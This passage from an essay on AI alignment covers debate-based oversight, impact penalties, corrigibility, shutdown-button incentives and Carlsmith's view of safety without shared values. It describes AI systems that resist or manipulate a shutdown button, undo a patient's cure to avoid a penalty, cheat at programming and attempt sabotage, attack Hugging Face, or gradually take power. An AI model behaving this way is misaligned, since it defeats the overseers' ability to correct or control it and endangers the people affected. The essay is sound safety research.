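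Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using code and logic puzzles with five pairs of models. In three pairs, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A superintelligent critic would easily meet the first condition, but the judge may be unable to check its claims.

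People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Only the people corrected their judgements. This result is encouraging for human oversight, but less so for plans in which weaker AI systems do most of the judging. The difference from the other two studies may come from the tasks, since a model can check code more directly than a claim about a discovery.

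None of these experiments involved a judge far less capable than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Narrow tasks

A designer can also make judgement easier by choosing a narrower task. If a system has to prove a theorem in a formal language, a simple program can check the proof, and nobody has to specify human preferences in general. Passing the check is then an almost exact proxy for what the designer wants from the output itself.

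The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a broader case for narrow systems in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). He argues that AI companies train general models on one imperfect metric after another, such as user approval or the share of tasks completed. Each round adjusts the whole model, which he suspects distorts its behaviour in other areas. He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and applications for single domains that use only some of a general model's abilities. He reasons that optimising a model to score well on legal work shouldn't cause wider problems if the model does nothing else.

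Acemoglu acknowledges that nobody can be sure of this diagnosis, because the models are too complex and opaque. Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat at programming also attempted sabotage, which gives the diagnosis some support. His advice about simple metrics is less convincing. The boat-race score was very simple, and the agent exploited it because of what it left out. A simple metric is safe only if the system can't affect much that the metric omits, so most of the protection has to come from limiting what the system can do.

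A narrow task doesn't impose that limit by itself, because a general model working on it still has its general abilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a small task with a definite criterion, and the grid agent that Marklund and colleagues imagine only has to maintain software. Acemoglu's proposal would help more if developers built systems that lacked the abilities and access needed to do harm elsewhere, but a system for cybersecurity or biology needs dangerous abilities to do its job.

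Even a goal with a natural end point can call for unlimited effort. Suppose a system must fill one cauldron and maximises the probability that it is full. After the system pours the water, that probability might be 99 percent. Better sensors could raise it to 99.9 percent, and guards to keep people away could raise it further. The designer could instead ask for a probability of at least 99 percent, but a drastic plan that reaches 99.9 percent would also satisfy that instruction.

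### Penalties for side effects

An *impact penalty* is meant to exclude drastic plans without listing them. In a common form, the system maximises

R − λ · D(s, s_b),

where R is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the system acts, and s_b is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. D measures the difference between the two states, and λ sets the price of each unit of difference. One choice of D compares how well the system could achieve a range of other goals from each state. A system that seized a power station would then pay a penalty because it had become able to do so much more.

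Penalizing differences from the baseline can give a system a perverse incentive, called *offsetting*, to undo the benefit of its own work. Suppose a medical system earns 10 points for a successful operation on a patient who would otherwise have died. The patient's survival differs from the baseline, which brings a penalty of 4, so the system scores 6. If the patient dies after the operation, the world is back near the baseline and the system scores almost 10.

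The designer can compare the world with what would happen if the system did nothing from now on, instead of from the start. The system might still escape the penalty if it withdrew care and let the patient die, since doing nothing would have the same result. The designer could add a rule for patients, but the penalty was supposed to make such rules unnecessary. The penalty treats a cure as a side effect because D contains no information about which changes people welcome. To add that information, the designer needs some of the knowledge that the penalty was meant to replace.

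### What a corrigible system would have to do

If people can't prevent every mistake, they could aim for a system that lets them fix mistakes. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out what this requires. The system should tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and it should not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, the system should repair it or at least tell the programmers. It should also keep these properties when it changes itself and build them into any other systems it creates.

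Even a shutdown button is hard to get right with a utility function. Suppose a system expects 100 units of utility from its normal work and 5 from shutting down when someone presses the button. It gains 95 by preventing the press. If the designer raises the reward for shutting down to 200, the system gains 100 by pressing the button or frightening someone into pressing it.

The designer can try to make the two cases equal by adding a correction of 95 to the value of shutting down. The expected value is then 100 either way, so the system has no reason to prevent or cause a button press. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the wire breaks and repairing it would lower the expected value by even one unit, the system leaves it broken. It likewise has no reason to build a button into any new system it creates. The paper finds no utility function that meets all its requirements.

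"The Off-Switch Game" instead tries to derive deference from the system's uncertainty, but that deference can disappear as the system becomes confident. Two later proposals make correction part of the system's aim.

Max Harms (2024) proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal, an approach he calls *corrigibility as singular target*. Correction will sometimes interfere with any other goal, but a system that aims only to be correctable has a reason to repair a broken shutdown button. Harms also hopes that an approximately corrigible system would help people find its remaining flaws. This is plausible for many errors, but less so for an error about what counts as correction, because the system could treat an attempt to fix that error as an attack on its corrigibility.

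Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses five separate objectives in strict order. Deference to people comes first, followed by preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping side effects small and, last, doing the task. No gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one, so even a very valuable task never justifies disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that this ordering works in a formal version of the off-switch game, and bounds the chance of a violation when the system learns the objectives imperfectly. The guarantee depends on how accurate the learned versions of "truth" and "deference" are in the situations the system encounters or creates. Nayebi also shows that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate the requirements.

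### Whether corrigibility is easier to specify

Corrigibility looks much simpler than human values, since a designer doesn't have to decide how much beauty is worth or whether boredom matters. People who disagree about what makes a good future could still agree that a machine should stop when its operators tell it to.

The first difficulty is manipulation. The specification can't forbid all influence, so it has to separate acceptable influence from the rest. Suppose a system truthfully reports three risks of shutting it down but leaves out two risks of letting it run. The operators may make the wrong decision as a result. To recognise this as manipulation, the system needs to know what the operators would consider relevant, which depends partly on what they care about.

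A correctable system also needs a way to determine whose corrections count. An engineer might order a shutdown while the company's board orders the system to continue, or a thief might use the engineer's password. A fixed list of authorised people is easy to write, but a system that relies on it would obey a listed person who was giving orders under threat. A system that looks beyond the list has to judge which instructions are legitimate, and a mistake could lead it to resist its real operators.

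Even so, corrigibility may need much less precision than a full account of human values. A designer can err on the side of caution by forbidding some harmless kinds of persuasion or requiring two people to approve any major change. Such rules make the system less useful, but too much caution is rarely catastrophic, whereas an error in either direction in a maximiser's account of what is valuable can be harmful. Corrigibility therefore requires some knowledge of human values but probably not all of it, and nobody has measured how much.

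### Safety without shared values

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the claim that superintelligent agents might become able to disempower humanity from the claim that they might be motivated to do it. He concentrates on the second, while noting that people can also monitor AI systems and limit what they can do.

On this view, a system is safe in the most important respect if it doesn't choose to take control when it could. Carlsmith thinks discussion of alignment has often used the wrong standard, an AI whose values people would be happy to see optimised without limit. He would count the problem as solved if people avoided a takeover, gained the main benefits of superintelligence and could get some of those benefits from the dangerous systems themselves. A system could meet this standard without wanting exactly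 what people want, just as a doctor can treat patients well without sharing their religion or politics.

Corrigibility is not the only way to keep a system from seizing power. A system might object to being shut down and still refuse to seize power, as most people would. Its choice also depends on its circumstances. Fairly weak scruples may be enough if takeover is difficult and honest work gives the system much of what it wants, but if takeover is easy, the outcome depends almost entirely on its motives.

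This weakens the numbered argument considerably, because a specification can be safe without capturing what people want, as long as it makes the system reliably refuse to take control. That requirement is smaller but still strict, since the system has to refuse the first time it gets a real opportunity, and people can't safely create one as a test. A general model can also gain power gradually by acquiring money, access and influence, so the system needs to detect when ordinary work has become a takeover.

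A system that is safe in this sense still needs instructions, and people can give it bad ones. If they ask it to reduce outages, they are using a proxy again, though they can check the result and change the request. They also have to decide who gives the instructions. Acemoglu's questions about alignment, "Which humans? Whose objectives?", are especially important for an obedient superintelligence because it could give whoever controlled it enormous power over everyone else.

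Carlsmith considers it an extremely risky last resort to let AI systems take over in the hope that their values are good enough. He adds that building willing servants also raises ethical questions if AI systems have interests that matter morally. If people never hand over control, they can put off fully specifying what they want for as long as they can supervise the systems that act for them.
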